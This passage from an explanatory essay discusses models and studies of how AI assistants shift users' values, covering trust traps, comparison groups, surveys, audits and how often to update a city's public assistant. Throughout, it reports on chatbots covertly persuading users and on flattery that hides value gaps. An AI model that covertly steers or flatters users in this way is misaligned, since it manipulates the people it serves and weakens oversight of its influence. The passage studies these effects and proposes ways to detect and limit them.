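| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.020 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.004 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 26 |

The gap doesn't depend on α. In the first three rows, an assistant with no influence and one that has multiplied its user's lag by five match their users' values equally well. A developer who checks only for this match can't tell these cases apart, so a match doesn't show that adaptation works.

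Users wouldn't notice either. In the model, people use an assistant less as its values diverge from theirs, but with the default settings they still have a 99.8 per cent chance of using it when the gap is 0.02. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any gap.

Raising the learning rate λ from 0.1 to 0.5 brings the user's lag close to what it would be without AI influence. In the simulations, faster learning also greatly reduced the delay in recovering from shocks, which was much longer when influence was above 0.25 and the learning rate was below 0.1. Faster learning has less effect if the assistant also filters what people learn about the world. With α and λ both at 0.1, a user who gets half of their information about the environment through the assistant lags by 0.18 instead of 0.08, while the gap remains 0.02.

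People's values also shape the environment, for example when voters elect the councils that plan streets. Tomašev and colleagues add a term that pulls the environment towards the population's average values. If that pull is as strong as the user's own adaptation, 0.05, the drift slows from 0.002 to 0.001 even without AI influence, and to 0.00067 with influence at 0.1. Slower drift is easier for Freedman's sliding-window jury to track. The staleness term in her bound would fall by a third because the assistant was slowing the change in people's values.

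### Is there one best set of values?

Lagging behind the environment is bad only if the environment is moving in a good direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every change as one that people should adapt to, including changes that erode human rights. In a society turning against a minority, the model would count people who still defended the minority's rights as badly adapted.

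The assumption also fits poorly with pluralism. In the model, each community has its own best values on local matters, but everyone shares one optimum on the 40 dimensions that represent broad social values. People have lasting reasons to disagree about many of these. A resident who can't walk far and one who has no car may always want different things from the same street, and neither view is an outdated version of the other.

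Part of the model still applies without the assumption. In the worked example, the user lags by 0.08 with AI influence and by 0.04 without it. The difference is how far the assistant has moved the user's values from where they would otherwise be, whether or not that is an improvement. Carroll and colleagues define influence similarly, as a departure from how a person's reward function would have developed if the AI had done nothing.

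Under the same equations, an assistant can also reduce disagreement. Suppose two communities would settle at +1 and −1 on some question, and every assistant also follows neutral values that its developer chose and fixed at 0. With α, λ and the pull of the developer's values all at 0.1, user adaptation at 0.05 and no contact between the communities, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves their disagreement even though no one tried to persuade anyone. A developer who exempts some commitments from updating should therefore expect them to influence opinion, which is another reason to exempt only a few.

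### A comparison group

The most direct way to measure displacement is to compare users with similar people whom the assistant hasn't influenced. Velez and colleagues did this for one instruction on one subject. No study described here has used such a comparison to decide how to update an AI system.

People who avoid AI by choice probably differ from everyone else in other ways, so the city would have to decide at random which residents use the assistant. *The social consequences of AI delegation* suggests that an AI-free human baseline may no longer exist, and even a resident who never uses a chatbot talks to neighbours who do. It would be more practical to give some residents a version of the assistant that sets out the main positions on contested questions and never picks one. Comparing them with residents who use the ordinary version would measure the effect of the assistant picking a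 side, but not the effect of using an assistant at all. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run similar trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

Detecting a small effect requires large groups. The city would need about 19,000 people in each group to reduce chance differences to one percentage point, the size of the covert effect on support for a monthly payment.

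If the groups differ, the city has to decide which one to follow in its next update. Following the comparison group corresponds to the natural-shifts notion and has the same weakness. Some residents may have changed their minds because the assistant told them something true and relevant that the comparison group never heard.

### Surveys outside the assistant

An independent survey reaches people whom the assistant's own feedback misses. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot had covertly argued with them were slightly less willing to keep using it. If people who dislike an assistant's slant leave, the remaining users will seem increasingly satisfied with it. The city already avoids this problem by surveying a sample of all residents.

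A survey can't undo influence that has already happened, so Bob would give an independent interviewer the same answer he gives the AI. Asking people why their views changed and whether they are glad of it would help, but someone the AI had successfully converted would also give reasons and say they were glad.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should measure and regulate influence on people's preferences. For instance, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and there should be limits to prevent manipulation. The proposal is conceptual, and measuring reflective endorsement faces the same difficulty as the survey.

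Audits are easier to carry out. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could regularly send it the same prompts and check whether its answers become more political. An audit would catch a new slant sooner than a slant that had been there from the start. Another option is to prepare users, which has had mixed results so far. Warnings failed in the writing-assistant experiments, but Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Orchinik and Rand in which a short lesson about AI helped protect people against political persuasion.

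Some remedies exist only in simulations. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trains a model to recognise when earlier evidence is coming back to it, which reduced amplification in a simulated loop. Tomašev and colleagues simulate an assistant whose influence weakens whenever its user's values fall behind those that suit the environment. Its user recovered from a shock that trapped the user of an ordinary assistant, but the assistant also had to learn faster. Otherwise, its outdated model later pulled the user back. A real assistant can't observe which values suit the environment, so it would need an indirect sign that its user was falling behind.

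### Faster or slower updates

The two main models seem to conflict on the effects of updating. In the DeepMind model, an assistant that learns faster does less harm. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, an AI that learns more strongly from people is more likely to cross the lock-in threshold, and diversity among real users fell faster after new versions came out.

The difference comes partly from what each model measures. In the DeepMind model, λ is the speed at which a personal assistant catches up with its user, so a high λ means the assistant pulls the user less toward their past values. In the lock-in model, λ₁ is the weight a shared system gives each person's belief before passing the combined result to everyone. Faster updates should therefore suit personal assistants better than a public system that gives everyone the same answer.

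The jury in the city's public assistant combines many people's values into one choice. Updating the assistant more often keeps it current, but any effect its answers have on people's values also reaches its later answers sooner. Nobody has compared faster and slower updates on real people. The city could do so by updating the assistant every quarter in some randomly chosen districts and every two years in the rest, then surveying people in both groups.
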